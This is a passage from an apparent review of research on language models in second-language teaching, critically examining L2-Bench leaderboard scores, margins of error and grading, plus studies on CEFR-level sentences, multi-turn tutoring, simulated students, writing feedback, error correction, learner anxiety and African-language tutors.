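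The tie has several possible explanations. The experts' editing may have added little that other practitioners valued, or the newer model may have improved enough to make up for the lack of an editor. Practitioners may also have had strong but opposite preferences, which would average out to about half. The platform did not let them rate two answers as equally good, as Edgell and colleagues acknowledge, so a tie could mean either that the answers were equally good or that practitioners disagreed about which was better. Under any of these explanations, we still don't know how a model compares with a good teacher working alone.

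The tie also affects the grading, because the judge uses the reference answer as its guide. Reference answers should earn full marks on their own rubrics, but practitioners who marked them passed only 80.9% of the criteria. Edgell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in judgements about teaching. Some of the answers may also fall short. Bias against AI is another possible cause. Edgell and Kennedy had expected some, and the platform labelled everything practitioners marked as the "AI response", including the reference answers.

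The reference answers are still useful, because the judges agreed with people more often when they had them. They are best understood as examples of decent answers. If teachers wrote a few hundred answers without AI, a blind test could show whether models match human work, and the judges would have reference answers that did not originate with Claude.

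## How well do models plan lessons and write materials?

L2-Bench is the broadest comparison of models on lesson planning and materials writing. In July 2026 Edgell and colleagues published scores for nine models, each run three times on all 1,000 tasks. They used every provider's default settings, so the scores show what a school or publisher would get without tuning.

| Rank | Model | Score | Margin of error (95%) |
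|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | ±0.7 |
| 2 | GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | ±0.7 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | ±0.7 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | ±0.7 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | ±0.8 |
| 6 | Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% | ±0.8 |
| 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% | ±0.9 |
| 8 | Qwen3 32B | 65.8% | ±1.2 |
| 9 | Magistral Small | 50.7% | ±1.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost about a seventh of the available points. Some of that loss comes from the judge's mistakes, since even flawless answers would average only about 94% at the error rates calculated in the previous section. Seven models finished within seven points of each other, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points below the lowest of them.

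### What the margins of error cover

Edgell and colleagues treat their 1,000 tasks as a sample from a much larger set of tasks that they could have written. The standard error (SE) of a model's score combines two sources of variation:

**SE² = (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task ÷ 3) ÷ 1,000**

Differences between tasks account for 85% to 92% of the total variance, so running each task more often would barely narrow the margin of error. Halving it would take about four times as many tasks.

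The margin therefore shows how far a score might move if the team had written a different 1,000 tasks in the same way. It doesn't include the judge's errors or the effect of rewording the request, which is the same in all three runs. It also applies only to this mix of tasks, so a school that mainly wants tests could see a very different average.

The ranges for GPT 5.4 (83.4% to 84.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.7% to 84.2%) overlap, although Edgell and colleagues write that neighbouring models' margins overlap only in the middle of the table. The overlap does not prove a tie, because both models answered the same tasks and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the correlation between their task scores were above about 0.5, the 0.7-point gap would be too large to attribute to the choice of tasks, though it could still come from the judge's scoring.

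There is also reason to doubt that the 504 tasks Edgell and colleagues sampled for the practitioner study were a random selection. When they recalculated the results on those tasks, the ranking stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 rose to 87.3%, which implies only about 83.7% on the other 496. A random split would almost never produce that gap, which is more than five times its standard error. Eight of the nine models did better on the sampled tasks.

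The tasks that practitioners did not rate must therefore differ from those they did. They may be harder, or they may have weaker rubrics that mark down good answers. Either way, the practitioners' ratings are less convincing evidence about the unrated tasks.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT 6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have now succeeded the three leading models. Surge AI, a company that tests models on professional work, already ranks the new models on GDP.xlsx, its benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. The published L2-Bench data, *L2-bench results in EveryEvalEver format*, covers only the original nine models, though Oxford University Press promises to keep the leaderboard up to date.

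Newer models would probably score higher, and anyone can test them with the released software. But the tasks and reference answers have been public since July 2026, so a model trained after that may have seen them. Edgell and colleagues put a unique string of characters in the dataset so that developers can find it and exclude it from training. They also kept a set of similar tasks private. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably learned some of the answers.

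### Stronger on plans than on conversation

All nine models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities. Edgell and colleagues found them weaker at acting as a conversation partner, giving feedback and evaluating a learner's performance.

The best models perform fairly evenly across competencies. The competency a task belongs to explains 8.9% of the variation in Claude Opus 4.7's task scores and 18.9% in Magistral Small's. Based on these shares and the margins of error, Claude's score on a typical competency is about 3 points from its average, and Magistral Small's is about 9 points from its own. A teacher using Claude would therefore notice bigger differences between individual lesson-planning requests than between planning and feedback overall.

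No model led in every area. Other models narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.7 at managing activities, presenting language points and assessing students. GPT 5.4 came second overall, but as a conversation partner it finished behind Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all smaller models.

Knight and Edgell's explanation for the pattern is that planning tasks are clearly defined and follow predictable formats, while conversation depends on context and on reading another person. This is plausible, since a 45-minute lesson has a conventional structure that appears in many teachers' books, while a nervous learner's next sentence is harder to predict.

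Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, however. Edgell and colleagues observe that models almost always pass the shared criteria for surface qualities, such as formatting and staying on topic. Lesson plans give a model many chances to earn these points. In conversation tasks, 8 of the 20 positive points that the shared criteria give for staying in role depend on the speed of the reply, which the format cannot test. If the judge failed every answer on that criterion, a model would lose about 13 percentage points on a rubric with 60 positive points, far more than the typical gap between competencies for the best models. How often the judge did this is worth checking in the scored answers before concluding that models are poor at conversation.

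### Lesson plans, courses and tests

The scores by role give more detail on which professional tasks suit which model. Most models scored lower on learners' requests than on teachers', a difference that the next section examines. The table below covers the professionals and leaves out Magistral Small.

| Model | Teachers (711 tasks) | Curriculum designers (69) | Teacher trainers (55) | Assessment developers (29) |
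|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.9% | 79.4% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% | 80.8% | 86.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 79.9% | 88.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | 55.3% | 72.8% | 37.9% |

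The models differ most on assessment work. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores about 7 points below Claude Opus 4.7 on teachers' requests and 15 points below it on requests from assessment developers. Each score on the assessment developers' requests has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points because there are only 29 tasks, but a 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Knight and Edgell report that the highest-scoring model can cost roughly 100 times as much as cheaper ones they tested. For everyday lesson plans, a cheap model that scores five points lower may be good enough, because the teacher reads the plan and can fix it. Using a cheap model to write tests looks riskier, because a faulty question or mark scheme is harder to spot than a dull activity and can affect every learner's grade.

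### What makes a task "hard"?

Edgell and colleagues also report that the top three models scored between 69.9% and 73.4% on 267 hard tasks. They describe this as a notable drop that leaves room for improvement.

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | 267 hard tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% | 12.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% | 13.5 |
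| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 68.5% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 67.1% | 13.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% | 66.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% | 65.4% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8% | 53.3% | 12.5 |
| Magistral Small | 50.7% | 40.1% | 10.6 |

The team chose these tasks for the hard set because all three top models had scored below 80% on them, so each model's average on the set had to be below 80%.

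Selection alone could account for nearly all of the fall. If Claude's task scores followed a bell curve around 85.5%, with the spread of about 11 points that its margin of error implies, the scores below 80% would average about 73%. Claude's published score on the hard set is 73.4%. Real scores do not follow a perfect bell curve, but the match suggests that the hard-set score shows little more than that Claude's scores vary from task to task.

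The other six models' scores are better evidence that the tasks are difficult. Those models played no part in the selection, yet their scores fell by between 10.6 and 13.4 points, about as much as the scores of the top three.

These tasks may be hard because the teaching they require is demanding, but the rubric could also be flawed. If a criterion is ambiguous, or a written answer cannot meet it, every model will lose the points and the task will look hard. Edgell and colleagues take the unchanged ranking as a sign of genuine difficulty, but a flawed criterion that lowered every model's score by the same amount would also leave the ranking unchanged. Teachers could settle this by reading the 267 tasks and saying which ones they would find hard themselves.

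Some tasks also got into the set by bad luck, because the team used the same three runs to select the tasks and to score them. The team could remove this effect without new runs by selecting tasks on the first run and reporting scores from the other two.

On the 733 L2-Bench tasks outside the hard set, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 90%, which is close to the highest score the judge is likely to give. Nearly three-quarters of the benchmark may therefore be of little use for comparing the newest models.

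### Long answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, and L2-Bench has hardly any penalties for unnecessary text. Edgell and colleagues therefore calculated a version of the scores that rewards quality relative to length.

| Model | Original score (rank) | Adjusted for length (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% (1) | 84.0% (1) |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% (2) | 80.9% (4) |
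| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% (3) | 83.7% (2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% (4) | 81.7% (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% (5) | 80.6% (5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% (6) | 80.1% (6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% (7) | 77.1% (7) |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8% (8) | 66.3% (8) |
| Magistral Small | 50.7% (9) | 53.3% (9) |

GPT 5.4 loses the most from the adjustment, falling from second place to fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 stays first, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3, which is too small to mean anything. The adjustment cannot be a simple deduction for length, because six models gain from it. The paper describes it in words but gives no formula, so it is hard to tell how harsh the adjustment is.

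Whether a lesson plan is too long depends on the request. One criterion for lesson plans gives 9 points for instructions on how to set up and manage every activity. An inexperienced teacher may want that much detail, but a teacher with ten minutes before class needs one page. The original scores are the better guide for the first teacher and the adjusted scores for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasonable choices for both.

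### Do practice sentences match their level?

L2-Bench covers many kinds of material, but no learner uses what the models write for it. In *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) studied one narrow kind of material with many learners at a Japanese school. They tested whether sentences written by a model become harder for students as the sentences' intended level rises.

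They used the CEFR-J, a Japanese version of the CEFR that splits the lower levels into finer steps such as A1.1, A1.2 and A1.3. It lists 263 grammar structures, or 502 with their negative forms, and assigns each a level. For every structure, the small model GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten sentences on each of 11 topics, such as health or family and friends. This produced about 55,000 English sentences with Japanese translations.

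The app Grammar Gretel turned the sentences into exercises. Between January and May 2026, 291 students aged 14 and 15 used it in class and at home. The researchers removed answers that had timed out, the slowest 5%, and 5,662 multiple-choice answers given within about a second, too fast for anyone to have read the question. Almost 30,000 answers remained.

| CEFR-J level | Answers | Right first time |
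|---|---|---|
| A1.1 | 10,728 | 79.1% |
| A1.3 | 3,645 | 72.7% |
| A2.1 | 4,050 | 72.4% |
| B2.2 | 256 | 50.9% |

The sentences generally got harder at higher levels, but unevenly, and A1.3 and A2.1 were practically the same. In multiple-choice questions, students did worse at A2.2 (63.1%) than at the supposedly harder B1.1 (67.0%). More than 70% of the answers came from the three A1 levels, so the evidence for the upper levels is limited. At B2.2 the margin of error is at least 6 points.

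Students could pick their own level, which complicates the comparison. Woollaston and colleagues point out that stronger or keener students probably chose the advanced sentences. If so, those sentences looked easier than they would have been for the whole group, and the true decline is probably steeper.

A more serious problem is that the exercises might not test the grammar they were meant to practise. For multiple-choice and typing questions, the app hid one word at random, unless the student had asked to practise a particular part of speech. The model might write "She is reading a book" to practise the present continuous, and the app might hide "book". A correct answer would then show some vocabulary but no grammar. In multiple-choice questions, the three wrong options were random words from the same practice session, so a student could often reject them without knowing the target structure.

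Accuracy in this study is therefore a fair measure of how hard the sentences are in general, but it doesn't reliably show whether they teach the intended grammar. Accuracy also varied with the type of exercise. Students answered 76.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly on the first try, compared with 69.2% of questions where they had to type the word. Changing the exercise type would shift the difficulty by about as much as moving from A1.1 to A2.1.

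The study also tests the CEFR-J's levels and the model's ability to write for them at the same time. When accuracy falls as expected, the results support both. When it doesn't, as at A2.2, either the framework has put a structure at the wrong level or the model has written unsuitable sentences, and the answers alone cannot show which. Woollaston and colleagues suggest running the sentences through a program that estimates CEFR-J levels, and comparing them with sentences that teachers wrote. Comparing them with teachers' sentences would be more useful, and the app already contains some, which this study left out.

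### Teachers' judgements of plans

Research on how teachers plan with LLMs is plentiful enough for systematic reviews but weak on quality. *Task automation and instructional planning support with large language models* (Luna Chontal and Melendez-Armenta, 2026) reviewed work published from 2023 to 2025 and found 16 suitable studies, three of which were reviews. Teachers in these studies reported saving time and thought the resources were clearer or more useful. A later section covers trials that measured the time.

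The review covers teaching in general, and most of its evidence comes from small groups in higher education, with many self-reported outcomes. It also asked about "perceived quality", which is little evidence of whether a lesson would work, since a teacher may like a tidy worksheet that is too difficult for the class. Luna Chontal and Melendez-Armenta also found that results depended heavily on how teachers phrased their requests, which is a reason to expect more variation in schools than in L2-Bench, where the wording is fixed.

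Blinded comparisons are stronger evidence. Edgell and colleagues cite studies in which LLMs wrote teaching tasks and school lesson plans that were about as good as those people wrote. One of these studies was about physics problems, and its result does not guarantee that LLMs can write a good B1 reading lesson.

For English teaching, the most direct blinded evidence is the L2-Bench comparison from the previous section, which found no clear preference in any of the planning competencies. But with about 117 comparisons per competency, the margin of error is around plus or minus 9 points, so the test could easily have missed a preference of 57 to 43. At most, the result suggests that an experienced reader may not notice the difference between a good model's unedited plan and one that an expert has edited.

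### Which faults have researchers documented?

Knight and Edgell report that all nine models had problems with cultural sensitivity, suitability for the learner's level, assumptions about resources, and data privacy. A lesson plan may be unusable if it is at the wrong level or needs equipment the class doesn't have. Knight and Edgell do not say in their post how often lesson plans in particular had these problems.

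Teachers may also worry about unrealistic timings and generic activities. L2-Bench's rubrics include criteria for both, but the leaderboard combines these scores with those for the other criteria. Edgell and colleagues have promised to release all 27,000 scored answers. Once they do, a researcher could count how often each model failed each criterion. Those counts would be more useful to teachers than the overall ranking because they would show what to check in each model's work, such as timing or level.

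## How well do models support learners directly?

A learner who uses a model directly often has nobody to check its replies. A learner makes the request in 91 of the L2-Bench tasks. The table compares the models' scores on these tasks with their scores on teachers' requests and omits Magistral Small.

| Model | Learners' requests (91 tasks) | Teachers' requests (711 tasks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
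| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 83.8% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 85.7% | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 81.0% | −0.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 78.2% | 84.4% | −6.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.6% | 79.1% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.8% | 80.9% | −4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2% | 79.0% | −2.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.0% | 67.1% | +4.9 |

Edgell and colleagues rank Gemini 3.1 Pro first on learners' requests, but it leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.4 points. If scores vary by about 11 points from task to task, as they do across the whole benchmark, an average over 91 tasks has a margin of error of a little over 2 points. A different set of 91 tasks could easily change the order of the top three. The 4.7-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 is harder to explain by chance.

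Most models did worse for learners than for teachers, and the marking may be part of the reason. The criterion on suitable language carries more weight when a learner will read the answer. If the other criteria total 60 points, an answer written at too high a level loses 13 percentage points when it is for a learner and about 3 when it is for a teacher. GPT 5.4 had the largest drop between teachers and learners, and it also lost the most when Edgell and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. The two results may be connected, because long answers are harder for learners to read than for teachers, but the published scores are not detailed enough to confirm this.

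Qwen3 32B is an exception to the pattern. It did better with learners, probably because their questions often need only a few clear paragraphs, whereas it struggled badly with long, structured documents such as tests. Learners may also ask for conversation practice, a correction or reassurance, and the average is a poor guide to how well a model handles each.

### Conversation practice in a single reply

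Suppose an A2 learner is practising with a model that plays a waiter. The waiter asks "Still or sparkling?" and the learner answers "Yes." A good conversation partner notices the misunderstanding and tries something easier, such as "Water with gas, or no gas?", then something else if that fails too.

L2-Bench can test very little of this because its tasks are single-turn. The shared criteria give 28 positive points for conversation, but if the learner's request opens the conversation, a grader can properly judge only the 6 for using the key language. The other 22 depend on the speed of the reply, what the learner said earlier and how the model reacts when the learner struggles.

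If a task ends with the learner's "Yes," the grader can see the model's one attempt to repair the conversation but not whether it worked. The low conversation scores on L2-Bench are therefore weak evidence that models are poor conversation partners.

### Does a model get worse as a conversation goes on?

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the preceding conversation from the difficulty of the request. It takes ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a common chatbot test, and puts up to seven related requests before each one, with replies from an older model, GPT-4. The model under test answers the final request twice, with and without this history, and a judge, GPT-4.1, chooses the better answer.

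If the conversation history made no difference, a model's answer in conversation would beat its answer without the history half the time. For nine of the ten models it won less often than that, including GPT-5.2 (47.6%) and GPT-5 Chat (40.2%). The exception was a small model, Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. General ability did not prevent the drop. GPT-5 Chat did clearly worse in conversation than alone, even though its answers in conversation had the best record of the ten when the judge compared them with GPT-4's answers to the same requests without the history.

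These were general requests, not language lessons, and newer models may have closed the gap. The problem is probably fixable, since Graf and colleagues raised a small open model's win rate from 30.1% to 42.9% by training it on 10,000 extra conversations. The test may also understate the problem for tutoring, because each final request made sense without the earlier ones, so a model could ignore them and still answer well. A model playing the waiter in the restaurant can't ignore earlier turns, because the learner's "Yes" means nothing without the question before it.

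The design would work for L2-Bench with little change. A researcher could place six ordinary grammar questions before the message from the learner who panics when speaking, and check whether the model's answer becomes colder, longer or harder to read than its answer to that message alone.

### A student who does something new at every turn

In both tests above, the learner's lines are fixed in advance. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to play a student who responds to the tutor. It covers school mathematics, but the method would suit conversation practice well.

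One benchmark has 12 rules for a good tutor, each in the form "in this situation, do this". For example, a tutor whose student asks for the answer must not solve the problem. Before each turn, the program picks one of nine actions at random for the simulated student to perform, such as getting a step right, making a mistake, saying something ambiguous, going off topic or expressing an emotion. A judge then checks the tutor's reply against the rules that apply to that action.

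Each action is equally likely, so rare situations come up as often as common ones. In real lessons, a student might say something ambiguous once an hour, so a researcher would need a huge number of transcripts to learn how a model handles it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest when their instructions included all 12 rules. The table also shows Claude's results when brief instructions told it only to guide the student without revealing the solution.

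| What the rules cover | Claude Sonnet 4.5, brief instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 12 rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and emotions | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Explaining and adapting | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Dealing with errors | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Handling distraction | 76% | 94% | 82% |
| Guiding with questions | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| Ending a solved problem | 63% | 70% | 31% |
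| Asking what the student means | 2% | 47% | 31% |
| **All rules** | **73%** | **82%** | **73%** |

The models were good at encouragement but very poor at asking for clarification. Across all 14 combinations of model and instructions, they followed the clarification rule only about 12% of the time. The highest rate, 47%, came from a lucky run. When Mussabayev and colleagues repeated the test five times, Claude averaged 38% and Gemini 18%.

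This weakness could matter more in a language lesson than in mathematics, because learners often write sentences with two meanings. If a learner writes "I am boring in this class," they probably mean they feel bored, but they may be worried that other people find them dull. A model that guesses will change the sentence to "I am bored." A teacher would ask which they meant, giving the learner useful practice at explaining themselves. A learner can also ask the model to check before it corrects. Instructions helped Claude a lot here, though they did not solve the problem.

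Longer instructions can also make a model less reliable. GPT-5 sent an empty reply in 265 of 650 turns when its instructions included all 12 rules, compared with 17 with the brief version. Mussabayev and colleagues treat this as a technical fault, and it may well be one, but a nervous beginner might think a blank reply meant they had said something wrong.

The results depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the winner. On conversations written to follow or break the rules, its verdicts were correct 84.4% of the time. To check for favoritism, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the top two models' conversations again. Claude still won, by 84.3% to 79.0%. The team says this preserved the original gap of 5 points, but their table shows an original gap of 9 points, so changing the judge seems to have cut Claude's lead by nearly half. Edgell and colleagues compared their Claude judge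 with a DeepSeek one, but only on answers Claude had written, so they could not test for favoritism in this way.

A version for language learning would need different rules. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that theirs reflect a Western, Socratic style in which the tutor guides the student to an answer with questions. Constant leading questions would make conversation practice unnatural, for example when the tutor plays a waiter taking an order. One suitable rule is L2-Bench's criterion about simplifying when the learner does not respond properly, which a simulated learner could test by deliberately responding badly.

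### Can a simulated learner stand in for a real one?

Simulated students proved a weak way to measure learning, because a model that plays a beginner already knows the language. This matters less in SIT-Eval, where the student's knowledge does not affect the score. The student only has to create a situation, and the judge scores what the tutor does next.

The situations still have to resemble real ones. Mussabayev and colleagues admit that choosing actions at random produces fragmented conversations with sudden changes in behavior, and they have not checked how closely these resemble real lessons. *SimulatorArena* (2025) pointed out that no benchmark had systematically tested whether simulated users are good substitutes for human evaluation. It also criticized the main alternative, prewritten messages, for producing shallow and unnatural conversations.

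*TeachLM* (2025) describes a more careful way to simulate students. The developers fine-tuned models to play students and favored versions whose conversations were statistically similar to those between real people and AI. Ten simulated students each held ten conversations with the tutor under test, so each result was based on 100 conversations, which limited the effect of chance. For language teaching, developers would need transcripts of real learners at each CEFR level, including the silences and the answers that miss the point, because a polite, fluent simulated beginner would make every tutor look good.

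### Feedback on 20,000 drafts

Models can give feedback on a learner's writing without any conversation, and researchers have studied this kind of help with far more real learners. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, ran feedback systems in a compulsory online university English course. The 1,899 students, nine in ten of them at B1, wrote 20,255 drafts of short essays. After submitting a draft, students could open comments that each highlighted an error and explained the problem and how to fix it, but they had to make the changes themselves.

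All three systems used GPT-4o to correct the draft but differed in how they wrote the comments. One filled in templates. The second had GPT-4o write comments on the differences between the original and corrected sentences. The third had it write one comment for each change. Four experienced English teachers rated a sample of comments, and students could mark any comment with a like or a dislike.

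| How the system wrote comments | Teachers' average rating (out of 5) | Comments that explain what is wrong and why | Likes, as a share of students' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 3.14 | 28% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o, freely | 4.51 | 99% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, one comment per change | 4.36 | 98% | 93.1% |

The teachers saw a large difference between the templates and GPT-4o, but the students liked nearly everything. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to the comments students liked and 3.83 to those students disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure fundamentally different things.

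Teachers and students may want different things, but the study's failure to find a link between their judgments is thin evidence for it. The students gave only 45 dislikes in the whole course, and the difference was in the expected direction and only just missed significance (p = 0.0625). The teachers also agreed only moderately on overall quality (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.45), and noisy ratings could hide a real connection.

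The likes are a poor guide to what most students thought, because they came from 259 students, about one in seven on the course, and students rated only about 3% of the comments they viewed.

Half of the students never opened the feedback, and students overall looked at comments on only one draft in seven, so the quality of the comments made no difference for most drafts. L2-Bench cannot detect this problem because all its learners have already asked for help. It is hard to know why students didn't read the comments. They may have cared only about the automatic score that appeared with each draft, or they may not have wanted to read a list of their mistakes.

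The systems produced about seven comments per draft of 200 to 250 words, and the third system was designed to comment on every change. L2-Bench awards 5 points for feedback that covers only what matters most for the learner and 6 for feedback that mentions something the learner did well. The teachers in this study judged one comment at a time, so their ratings don't measure whether seven comments were too many.

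Teachers accepted between 92% and 98% of the underlying corrections, depending on the system and the sample. With seven comments per draft and errors spread evenly, an error rate of 3% to 5% would put at least one bad correction in 20% to 30% of drafts. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but a B1 student would struggle to tell which comment was wrong.

The teachers also disagreed about whether students would understand the comments. Their agreement was close to chance, and below chance for A2 students. Experienced teachers apparently cannot predict very well what weak readers will find clear, so asking a few A2 learners to explain a comment in their own words would give better evidence than more expert ratings.

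### Correcting without explaining

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested six models on 20 sentences based on mistakes in the homework of biotechnology students learning English for their field. The models had to find, correct and explain the errors. Fifteen sentences contained a total of 39 grammar errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a scientist would use a technical term, such as "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases".

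Every model corrected at least 38 of the 39 grammar errors, but of the 19 problems with technical terms, GPT-4o caught 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each caught 15. One sentence called a tomato pigment a "fat-liking colored substance". GPT-4o made small changes to the style but left the phrase alone, giving a student no reason to think it was wrong. Opus suggested "fat-soluble" and "carotenoid pigment" and explained why the everyday words did not suit scientific writing.

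The models also differed in how they handled cases where grammarians disagree, such as whether "Neither the results nor the methodology" takes "suggests" or "suggest". GPT-4o gave one form or the other depending on its settings and did not mention that there was a choice. GPT-5 explained the rule that the verb agrees with the nearer noun. GPT-5's explanation teaches the student something, while GPT-4o's answers could confuse a student who asks twice and gets two different corrections.

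The explanations also depended on the prompt. When Šekrst and Kovačić pasted the sentences into ChatGPT without any instructions, as a student might, it returned corrected sentences with no explanation. Language teachers call this a recast, in which the teacher repeats the sentence in its correct form without pointing out the change. Of the usual kinds of feedback, recasts are the least likely to lead learners to correct themselves. A learner who sends in "Yesterday I go to the market" and gets back "Yesterday I went to the market" may copy the new sentence without noticing the verb.

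Nearly all of GPT-4o's comments in the university course supplied the corrected form as well as an explanation, so students could copy the answer without reading the reason. A teacher who wants the learner to do some of the work might instead ask "What is the past of *go*?" and wait for an answer. Trials are needed to test whether this helps learners remember more.

GPT-4o caught 17 of 18 terms when the prompt named the subject, the lesson topic and the need for scientific language, up from 4 with the general prompt. Šekrst and Kovačić see the more specific prompt as a teacher's expertise written down as text. Students can supply some of that detail themselves, for example by typing "I am writing a biology report," but the answer to the general prompt contains no sign that they should.

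The grammar result is more reliable than the result on technical terms. It covers 39 errors and six models from three companies, although each error was a common one contained within a single sentence. The result on technical terms comes from only five sentences about tomatoes, so the exact scores mean little, but the jump from 4 terms to 17 is too large to dismiss. Every sentence also contained something to fix, so the test doesn't measure how often a model "corrects" writing that was already fine.

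### Learners who are afraid to speak

Language anxiety is worry about using a second language, especially when speaking it in front of others. It differs from general shyness. A confident manager may dread a phone call in English because she will sound less intelligent than she does in Polish, will have no time to look up words, and won't be able to tell whether a pause at the other end means confusion or impatience. These worries distract her from what she wants to say, so she speaks badly, avoids the next call, and gets less practice.

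L2-Bench has two groups of criteria for helping learners with emotional problems. The first covers identifying the learner's emotions and having some process for monitoring them over time. The second covers responding to those emotions, including empathy, confidence and managing one's own learning, as in the sample task about speaking anxiety. It also adds 2 points for acting on emotional problems in the short and long term.

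A good answer to the learner in that task would explain that panic is common and that speaking, unlike writing, gives no time to check. It would point out that the learner already knows a lot of English, which is evidence that they can succeed. Then it might suggest a small first step, such as recording a one-minute message for a friend.

These criteria are sensible, but they give empathy 7 points and following up only 2, although follow-up often matters more in a classroom. A student who dreads speaking in front of thirty classmates will gain more from a teacher who lets her rehearse with a partner first than from a kind sentence. A model also can't follow up or monitor anything in a single reply.

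The SIT-Eval results suggest that warmth is easier for models than other parts of tutoring. General-purpose models followed the rules on encouragement and emotions between 85% and 98% of the time. But following those rules shows only that the tutor gave the right kind of response, and models readily produce reassuring phrases. In the blind comparisons on L2-Bench, emotional support was the one area where practitioners clearly preferred the expert-edited answer to a model's own. Both results could be true if models are reliably kind but experts are better at saying something useful to the individual learner.

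In *Position*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that LLMs can be good language tutors if they work alongside teachers, but warn that assessment without human judgement may discourage learners or miss what motivates them. The feedback screen in the university course is a mild example, since its comments covered what was wrong and what to do, with no place for praise.

A chatbot appeals to anxious learners because nobody else hears their mistakes. Practising in private might build enough confidence to speak to people, or it might become a comfortable way to avoid doing so. A benchmark cannot distinguish these outcomes, since the same friendly conversation could lead to either. The criterion on managing one's own learning comes closest, because a good answer would encourage the learner to eventually move on from the chatbot.

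Some learners will reveal something more serious, such as being afraid to speak because classmates threaten them after lessons. A learner in that position most needs to hear that she should tell an adult or a person she trusts, but none of the shared criteria for emotional support mentions this advice. An answer could leave it out and still earn every response point by showing empathy, praising her progress and suggesting breathing exercises. Task writers can add a criterion for such cases. Until the planned safeguarding benchmark appears, a high score for emotional support is evidence of how a model responds to everyday nerves, not to learners in danger.

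### Languages with little text online

All the evidence above about language learning comes from English, which has far more text online than the languages many people want to learn. One large collection of web text used to train models has 1.8 billion documents in English. For some African languages, such collections have less than 0.01% as many. A model trained on so little text in a language may invent words or misuse real ones, and a beginner learning Tigrinya, for example, could not spot these errors.

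Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, tried to improve tutoring for English speakers learning ten African languages, among them Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Many languages with little text online do have a dictionary, so they collected almost 195,000 dictionary entries, which native speakers checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the entries into tutoring conversations and good answers to learners' questions. Starting from a dictionary entry ties each conversation to a real word with a known meaning. Smaller, weaker models wrote poor answers to pair with the good ones. The researchers then trained two small open models on the conversations and paired answers.

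A judge, GPT-5.2, scored the answers on four qualities: following the learner's request, teaching thoroughly, accuracy about the language and culture, and clarity.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.9% | 65.9% |

The training helped most where the model had been weakest. Llama's score for Amharic rose from 53.0% to 68.5%, and its scores for the ten languages ended within four points of one another. Four models that other developers had adapted for African languages did worse than ordinary models, averaging between 32% and 41%. Belay and colleagues suggest that the adapted models' training had covered subjects such as code and mathematics and had not prepared them to teach English speakers.

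The gains are probably real but easy to overrate. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, so the models were trained on material very similar to the test. Native speakers checked 100 examples of the generated data in each language, but no learners took part, and a language model marked the tutors' answers even though its knowledge of Tigrinya or Lingala may be patchy.

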